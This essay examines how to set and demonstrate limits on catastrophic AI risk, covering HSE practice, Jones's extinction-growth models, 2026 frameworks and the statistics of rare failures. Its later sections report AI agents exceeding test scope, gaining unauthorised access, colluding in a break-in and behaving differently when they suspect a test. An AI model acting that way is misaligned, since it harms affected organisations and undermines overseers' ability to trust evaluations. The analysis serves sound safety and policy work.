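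Technical standards are meant to fill in the details of the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido et al., 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why existing international standards fall short. They deal mainly with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could follow the existing standards and accept a risk to people because it was tolerable for the company. A new standard can focus on risks to people and require providers to document their criteria for accepting them. But if it specifies only a process, each provider will still choose its own level of acceptable risk, and a committee of technical experts has little authority to set one level for everyone.

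The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. Under the 2025 voluntary code of practice for these models, developers also write their own criteria for accepting risk.

### When HSE would ban an activity

Sometimes the only adequate way to reduce a risk is to stop the activity. HSE considers a ban when a risk is so high, and so difficult to control, that nobody could be confident that any reasonable control measure would work in practice. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer that vaporises easily. It also prohibits pottery glazes that contain lead in a form the body readily absorbs. Safer alternatives exist in both cases, so controlling the original hazard would take disproportionate effort.

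This reasoning would support a ban on giving an AI agent authority to launch nuclear weapons. No test could provide enough confidence in the agent, a single error could be irreversible, and humans can make the decision instead. A regulator could also prohibit agents that their operators can't shut down. Like the rule on glazes, these bans would prohibit a dangerous feature and still allow other uses of the technology.

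Banning all highly capable agents would require the broader finding that developers have no reliable control measures. Under HSE's test, a regulator could make this finding without a precise probability of catastrophe. If a developer accepts that its agents could defeat all its monitors and barriers, a regulator could reasonably refuse permission without knowing whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

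HSE also considers a ban when society does not accept a risk, even if experts think the controls are adequate. Britain bars people under 18 from certain work with lead partly for this reason. Such bans are rare because stricter regulation can often reassure the public. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historic risk of death was low. Public concern about AI could similarly justify licensing before anyone had shown that the risk was high, and then a ban if licensing did not settle the concern.

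A third possible ground is HSE's belief that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Applied literally to extinction, this view has the same defect as Taleb's precautionary rule, because no one can show that the probability is exactly zero. It could still be a reason to refuse activities that have a known route to extinction and little benefit.

A ban may come too late to remove a hazard that has already spread. HSE gives the example of asbestos, which workers still have to remove from old buildings before demolition. AI models that outsiders have downloaded would be harder to remove, because nobody has a list of every copy to check, as a surveyor can check a building for asbestos. For a ban to work, a regulator therefore has to decide on it before the developer releases the model for download.

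## Weighing benefits and deciding who sets the limit

The ALARP duty applies below an upper limit, which someone still has to justify. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries had chosen their limits, and found three main methods. Some regulators looked at risks people already accept, most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and a few weighed costs against benefits. None of these methods works well for a technology that might cure most diseases and might also cause human extinction.

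### Accepted risks, copied limits and cost-benefit analysis

Even if people tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying on the road, that is a weak reason for a regulator to let AI impose the same risk on each person. That individual risk could mean about 800,000 separate deaths a year worldwide or a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, and people who are willing to drive may not accept the chance of extinction. Drivers also benefit from their own journeys and can choose to stay at home.

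Copying a risk limit from another industry, such as nuclear power, works best when the two industries offer similar benefits, because a regulator who copies the limit assumes that the benefits are about the same size. America's nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. An AI agent that maintains networks could similarly be compared with the technicians who do the work now. But no existing industry offers what developers hope to get from their most capable systems, such as faster progress in every science. In a lecture for Markus Academy (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones called AI fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its risk of extinction comes with enormous potential benefits.

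Cost-benefit analysis counts benefits directly, but someone has to measure them. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Suppose the ratio were one death per £1 billion of revenue. An AI company with revenue of £100 billion could then cause an average of 100 deaths a year, which would permit a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. That is 10,000 times looser than the British F-N line extended to a million deaths. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue leaves out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, but including those would loosen the limit further.

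Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit. In their view, HSE's rule that some risks are unacceptable "whatever the benefits" applies when a company uses a limit, not when a regulator sets one. They also recommend a margin of safety that grows with the size and permanence of the harm.

### A model in which every year of AI use risks extinction

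Jones (2023) weighs extinction against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his first model, each year of AI use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a fixed chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society chooses T, and if humanity survives that long, it stops taking the risk and keeps its higher consumption forever.

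Jones sets the growth rate g at 10% a year, five times America's usual rate, to be generous about AI's benefits. He tries 1% and 2% for δ and says both values are made up.

The model also needs a value for life. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year on average, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Call this ratio v. Another year of AI use is worthwhile as long as the growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

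g > δ × v

With g at 10% and v at 6, the first year is worthwhile only if δ is below about 1.7%. If δ is 2%, society should not use the AI at all.

If δ is 1%, society should start, but stop when v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and gain less from additional consumption. How soon it reaches 10 depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing people get from consumption, and whose key parameter is γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

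| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to make the survivors 55 times richer. If the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2 or 3 instead, society stops running the AI within five years. The choice between these utility functions is partly a value judgement, and it changes the accepted risk by a factor of more than ten.

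In this model, making AI safer does not always lower the total risk, because people use it for longer. If δ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the formula for log utility recommends about 940 years of use, with a 61% chance of extinction. Sustaining 10% growth for 940 years is not realistic, but people also use safer AI for longer when γ is 2. They use it for 27 years instead of 4.5 and accept a total risk of 2.6%, so a tenfold improvement in yearly safety cuts the total risk by less than half. For any δ above zero, the best plan also has a date for stopping, so the model does not support running an AI system indefinitely at a constant hazard.

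The 1 in 60 figure is more than a million times Russell's yearly limit of 1 in 100 million. Most of the gap comes from assuming that each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10%, which no single company's service is likely to do. If the network-maintenance service raised world consumption by 0.001% a year, the same formula would justify a yearly extinction risk of at most 1 in 600,000. A company that defends its own risk by citing the benefits of AI as a whole is therefore claiming far too much benefit.

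### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is worthwhile.

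| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of catastrophe because wellbeing has a maximum. On the model's scale, people today are at 6 and the maximum is 7. If the alternative were no growth at all, reaching the maximum would justify a 1 in 7 risk. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 14.

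Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. The model discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, enough to offset a 25% chance of losing it.

People who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing the weight placed on the present lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives.

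This result relies on a disputed way of adding up lives. In a simpler example, Jones keeps the number of births per year constant, so doubling lifespans doubles the population. A utilitarian who counts total wellbeing would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks longer lives for some generations can't make up for the loss of all later ones would reject this. Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree and want a stricter limit.

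Jones acknowledges that the models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. If a one-year delay is added to the second model, with γ at 2, 10% growth and no change in lifespans, waiting reduces total welfare by about 0.2%. If adopting AI now carried a 4% risk of extinction, a year of research that reduced the risk to 3.8% would be worth the wait. If AI would also double lifespans, the research would have to reduce the risk to about 3.4%. So a risk that seems worth taking when the only alternative is never to use AI can be too high when a short delay would lower it.

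### People who have not agreed to the risk

In Jones's models, the gamble is worth taking if people's total gains exceed their total losses. A common objection is that this is the wrong test when the people at risk have not consented. A surgeon may not perform an operation with a 4% risk of death on an unwilling patient, however much patients gain from it on average. On this view, a company may not expose eight billion people to a 4% risk of extinction without their consent either.

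Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to accept extinction risk in return for faster growth, since extra consumption matters more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Any single limit between these figures exposes some people to more risk than they would choose and denies others a gamble they want.

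Koessler and colleagues list consent as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, but observe that risk thresholds rely mostly on the principle of utility. Regulators can still build in other principles. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Those people are particularly vulnerable, and many can't easily leave, just as nobody could escape an extinction by moving elsewhere.

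If everyone had to consent to every risk, though, one person could stop all air travel, because a plane might crash on their house. Refusing AI could also harm people who never agreed to the refusal, such as patients who would have lived if AI had led to a cure. Defenders of consent usually reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. This argument is somewhat convincing, but less so when a government makes the decision, because it has a duty to protect those patients too.

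The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less demanding rule. It allows people to expose someone to a risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test because most people both impose the risk and benefit from being able to travel. AI is further from meeting it because a few companies create a risk that everyone bears. Sharing the profits widely would help, but it wouldn't benefit people who are never born because humanity goes extinct.

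A vote could provide a kind of collective consent, and democracies routinely impose small risks on citizens who voted against them. But American voters can't consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, and nobody can ask future generations. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk is therefore too demanding. The lack of consent is still a good reason to set the limit far below what average gains would justify, and to set it in public.

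### Thresholds that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds because these directly concern harm to society, whereas a limit on capabilities may target abilities that turn out to be harmless. A threshold also commits a company to a limit before it has spent a billion dollars on a model and has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Without a threshold, the company could also estimate the risk and then ignore the result.

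Risk thresholds can also make safety spending more consistent. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking might unknowingly allow a 1 in 1,000 risk from one and a 1 in 100,000 risk from the other. Stating both as risks would reveal the difference, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could do this. Finally, a regulator that limits risk does not have to specify the safeguards. Companies can look for cheaper or better ones, and the rule does not become outdated when they find them.

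The main objection is still that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in infrastructure.

Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee or take responsibility for. Koessler and colleagues accept that the concern is valid but answer that regulators can specify which harms count. They think a threshold is most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable. An agent service that its developer runs itself fits this description well.

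Regulators could make it harder for companies to produce artificially low estimates by requiring a different assessor for each part of the risk, so that no single assessor controls the final number. For a biological attack, the parts might be having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. But small biases compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If all five assessors put their probability at half the true value, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value. Regulators would still need to check the estimates or make their own.

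The remaining objection is that people disagree about how much to value a life, future generations or the environment. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so the disagreement is a reason to start the discussion early.

Given these problems, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a threshold would not have to stop a release automatically. It could require the company to run more tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to refuse permission. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates.

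That last exception is risky when a company is judging its own service. If its estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the company has a strong incentive to assume the lower figure. It would be safer for someone with no stake in the outcome to take over the decision once the threshold is exceeded.

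### Why regulators rather than companies

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the threshold, and better incentives. Their main reason is that most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose a company worth £500 billion causes a catastrophe that kills a million people. At £2 million per death, the harm is £2 trillion, but the company can lose at most its own value, a quarter of the harm. If everyone died, the company's loss would be about 1/32,000 of the harm. A company that considered only its own losses would accept far too much risk, even if its estimates were honest and accurate.

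Regulators can also hold public consultations, as America's nuclear regulator did on its safety goals. They can bind every company at once, so a careful developer does not lose customers to a reckless one.

However, governments have their own interests, such as tax revenue and military advantage, and they answer only to their own voters. Their legitimacy also depends on people being able to see what they decide. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics faulted the White House for keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. They warned that officials might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. If a government set a catastrophe limit in secret, the public could not know what risk it was bearing, let alone object.

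### What companies have to do, or have promised, in late 2026

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting where people use the model. Governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds for severe risk.

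The EU's 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each major risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. Signatories then explain how they decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and commit not to proceed if it isn't.

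California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's Canvey criterion also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, while SB 53 gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk has to be.

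Developers' frameworks mostly define levels of capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two, "High" and "Critical", tied to severe harm such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Anthropic has also described risk in words, judging the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be "low" as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR has reviewed that claim.

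xAI's 2025 framework set numerical limits on test results rather than on the probability of catastrophe. One limit required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

The newest promises are in an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become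 law.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

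| Source of the rule or promise | Binding? | How it expresses the limit | Period over which it counts risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | Each company chooses, and may use capabilities or risk estimates | None |
| EU code of practice | No, but it helps show compliance with a binding law | Mainly capability tiers, with risk estimates optional | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Capability thresholds chosen by each developer, and a "material" risk | None, though developers review their frameworks yearly |
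| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Company policy | Capability levels | None |
| Anthropic's risk judgement | Company policy | The word "low" | None, only a date of July 2026 |
| White House accord | No | No stated limit, only controls and audits | None |

None of these sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so an auditor hired under the accord will have nothing to compare a risk estimate with. The auditor might find that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but be unable to tell the board whether that is enough.

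## Whether anyone can show that a limit is met

If a law set a maximum probability of catastrophe, an auditor would need evidence that a service stayed below it. The most direct evidence is a long run without a catastrophe, in tests or in real use. For limits as strict as the earlier examples, the run would have to be impossibly long.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and each test has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record would be surprising if p were large, so we can rule out every value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

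(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

To support a limit of p, a developer therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure. The table applies this to the network-maintenance service, with its 20,000 copies and two million actions a day.

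| Limit | Failure-free record needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per test | 30,000 tests | Days or weeks, if each test is short |
| 10⁻⁹ per action | 3 billion actions | 4 years for the whole service |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour for each copy | 3 billion hours | 17 years with 20,000 copies, or 342,000 years with one |
| 10⁻⁶ a year for the whole service | 3 million years | 3 million years |

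Running more copies shortens the test only when the limit applies to each copy separately. In the last row, the limit covers the whole service, so all 20,000 copies together provide one year of evidence per calendar year. A developer could run 1,000 simulated services at once, but the test would still take 3,000 years, and each simulation would need realistic hospitals, power grids and attackers.

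A clean record in real use is very weak evidence that a system meets a yearly limit. After one year without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly probability is 95%. It falls to 26% after ten years and 3% after a century.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and reactors long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

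Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the ten-hour target after 23 repairs. But rarer faults take longer to appear, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

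Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Some agent decisions might be this infrequent. If agents receive one request a day that could affect a power grid, testers could simulate 30 years of these requests, or about 11,000, fairly quickly. However, someone has to write realistic requests and judge each response, which may take much longer than running the tests.

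Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. More generally, its chance of lasting another s hours is t/(t + s). If the agent service had run for five years without a catastrophe, this observer would estimate a 1 in 6 chance of a catastrophe in the next year.

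An engineer who finds 1 in 6 absurdly high must have other reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several:

- **A good development process.** Even if a process had produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.
- **Separately written versions of a program that check one another.** They fail together more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for all of them.
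- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Every model update to an agent service could do the same, so a developer can't simply add the old model's clean record to the new one's.

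In its 1992 nuclear report, HSE said that the lowest failure probability anyone could justifiably claim for software in a reactor's safety systems was about 1 in 10,000 per demand. HSE still allowed computers in these systems, but new British plants had to back them up with simpler hardwired equipment. If the backup fails once in 1,000 demands and the two fail independently, both fail together once in 10 million demands. HSE based its figure on the assumption that designers had kept the software as simple as they could. Large AI models don't meet that condition, so 1 in 10,000 would be a generous claim for one.

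### Testing a dangerous task in steps

Testers can draw stronger conclusions from a few tests if a dangerous task has several steps and the agent fails at all of them. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, ten failures at each of four steps supported a 1% limit for 169 attempts if every failure erases the agent's progress, but for only ten attempts if failures don't erase it. The test results come from a 2024 evaluation of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models.

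If the agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each step, it would fail all 40 attempts only 2.5% of the time, so 8.8% is the worst case consistent with the record at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the agent would pass four steps in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row to complete the task. In B attempts, such a run can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. The chance is therefore at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

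If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes complete the task. In the worst case, its chance of finishing is 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven.

Testers need to observe more failed attempts when failures don't erase an agent's progress, and the difference grows with the number of attempts the limit covers. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, they need about 1,200 failed attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. A developer could therefore make its safety claim much easier to support by clearing an agent's files and memory after each failure, though this would make the agent less useful.

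All these figures depend on the untested assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the test. The assumption could be wrong if the agent learns from earlier attempts or finds a route that skips a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that testing a task step by step can underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task.

### Models that suspect a test

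An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model is suspicious in 90% of tests but never in real use, and always behaves safely when suspicious. Only one test in ten then provides evidence about real use. A developer with 3,000 clean tests would think it had shown a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, when the evidence supported only 1 in 100.

It is hard to tell whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it suspects a test. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake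 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. Until someone settles this, the newer models' results are weak evidence about what they would do in real use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test can provide some information about failures too rare to appear in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would make a model show a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response will usually get a safe one, but the estimated probability still shows that it is more dangerous than a query with a 1 in a billion chance.

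The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could extend the trend beyond their tests. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. If the method worked equally well for agents, a million test actions could forecast behaviour over a billion real ones, the number the network-maintenance service would take in 500 days.

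*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar idea. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful response is no more than τ. Among n new queries, the chance that at least one is more dangerous than τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 100,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, a system that receives 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such query. In an experiment with 7,725 queries, researchers used 30% of them to predict the risks in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but they covered only about 2.3 times as many queries as were used to make them.

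These methods are probably the most useful addition to ordinary testing, because they can warn a developer about a problem before it appears at scale. But they can't show that a system meets a very strict limit. A yearly limit of one in a million allows the agent service an average risk of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per action, far below the range in which anyone has checked the forecasts. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, but criminals looking for dangerous responses have a strong incentive to try different ones. Someone also has to estimate how often a harmful response leads to a catastrophe.

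### Risk models and expert estimates

A risk model divides a probability that can't be measured into parts that may be easier to estimate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend describing each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of its steps. They object that the estimates AI developers publish are mostly of capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model rather than its result. They suggest one arrangement in which developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

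For the network-maintenance service, one path to catastrophe might begin with a dangerous command to a power grid. Suppose the agents send one such command a year, the monitor misses 1 in 100, and the grid's own protection fails 1 time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the yearly risk from this path is 1 in a million. But if each of the three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000.

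Nuclear engineers can base many of their numbers on records of how often pumps and valves fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI lacks equivalent data. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. The paper therefore recommends estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but one that runs from one in a billion to one in a thousand can't show that a service meets a limit of one in a million.

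A risk model can also include a safeguard that isn't switched on. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A risk model that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong about those chats, even if it used an accurate miss rate for the filters.

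Where data are missing, experts must supply the numbers. Touzet and colleagues favour structured methods that test experts' calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match what happens. Experts can practise on questions with known answers, but a good record on common events doesn't prove they can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

The result of an expert survey can depend more on how an analyst combines the answers than on the answers. Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk at one in a million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is one in a million, but the average is about 1 in 1,000. A survey also has to specify the harm and the period, and the AI company leaders' estimates of 10% to 25% left out the period. Expert surveys are therefore more useful for finding disagreement, or a risk that a company has overlooked, than for certifying that a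 service meets a strict limit.

### Counting incidents

Safety engineers also study precursors, events that could have become catastrophes if other safeguards had failed. If a service has ten precursors a year and 1 in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner, but only if someone finds them all and knows how much activity produced them.

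Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates both difficulties. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

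Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, mainly because it includes a vast number of transcripts from other kinds of work. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The same is true of the AISI test in which 21% of runs went out of bounds.

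Bouke searched 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations for the information needed to estimate hazard rates. An estimate would require a record of how each attempt ended, including attempts that safeguards blocked and runs in which the agent stopped safely.

| What the evaluation recorded or released | Number of evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Actions outside the agent's limits, or violations of the task's rules | 87 |
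| Safe stops as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Running out of attempts separately from failure, at least partly | 20 |
| Step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |
| Everything needed to estimate the hazards | 0 |

The evaluations also used 17 different definitions of an attempt, from one use of a tool to a minute of running time. Ninety of them didn't specify whether the agent knew how many attempts it had. Developers could fix much of this with little effort by recording each attempt in a standard format, as Bouke proposes.

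Nine of the 22 incident reports also left it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. Reports tend to describe the successful attempt and omit the blocked ones before it, so nobody can calculate a success rate. In one case, a model tried to abort its task and then tried to give up seven more times, but the stop command didn't work. A record of only the final outcome would have made that model look more persistent than it was.

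Bouke's counts are uncertain too. A second reader, working separately, agreed about whether the agent had stopped safely in 77% of the incidents, but about whether its task was possible in only 55%.

Some incidents go undetected for weeks. OpenAI detected one agent's intrusion into an Australian statistics portal on 11 August 2026, 54 days after it happened. If an incident at the network-maintenance service went undetected for that long, the service would take 108 million actions while its operator believed that nothing had gone wrong.

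The largest incident in the audit was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the break-in. An independent investigation found that they knew it was out of scope.

OpenAI's figures point to one cause, the tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI's report omits how many attempts the agents made, so its figures aren't enough to calculate a hazard rate, let alone a probability of catastrophe.

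As a precursor, though, the break-in is strong evidence against some assumptions in a risk model. A model that treated 700 copies as independent would have put the probability of their acting together near zero. Any developer whose safety argument depends on such independence should now have to defend that assumption.

### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic tries to combine several kinds of evidence into one judgement and argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Misalignment here means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. In February the company had called this risk very low, according to The Next Web.

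The report's argument is a chain of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely and that, if it exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

An auditor could not compare these words with a numerical limit, because they fit very different probabilities reasonably well. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 and the safeguards fail 40% of the time, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not stop it is 1 in 50. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000 and the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the chance is 1 in 5,000.

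In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, reviewed the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

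The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning matters for a service with no end date because an argument based on limited capabilities no longer holds once the developer installs a more capable model. An argument based on strong safeguards might still hold, but the reviewers found that part less convincing.

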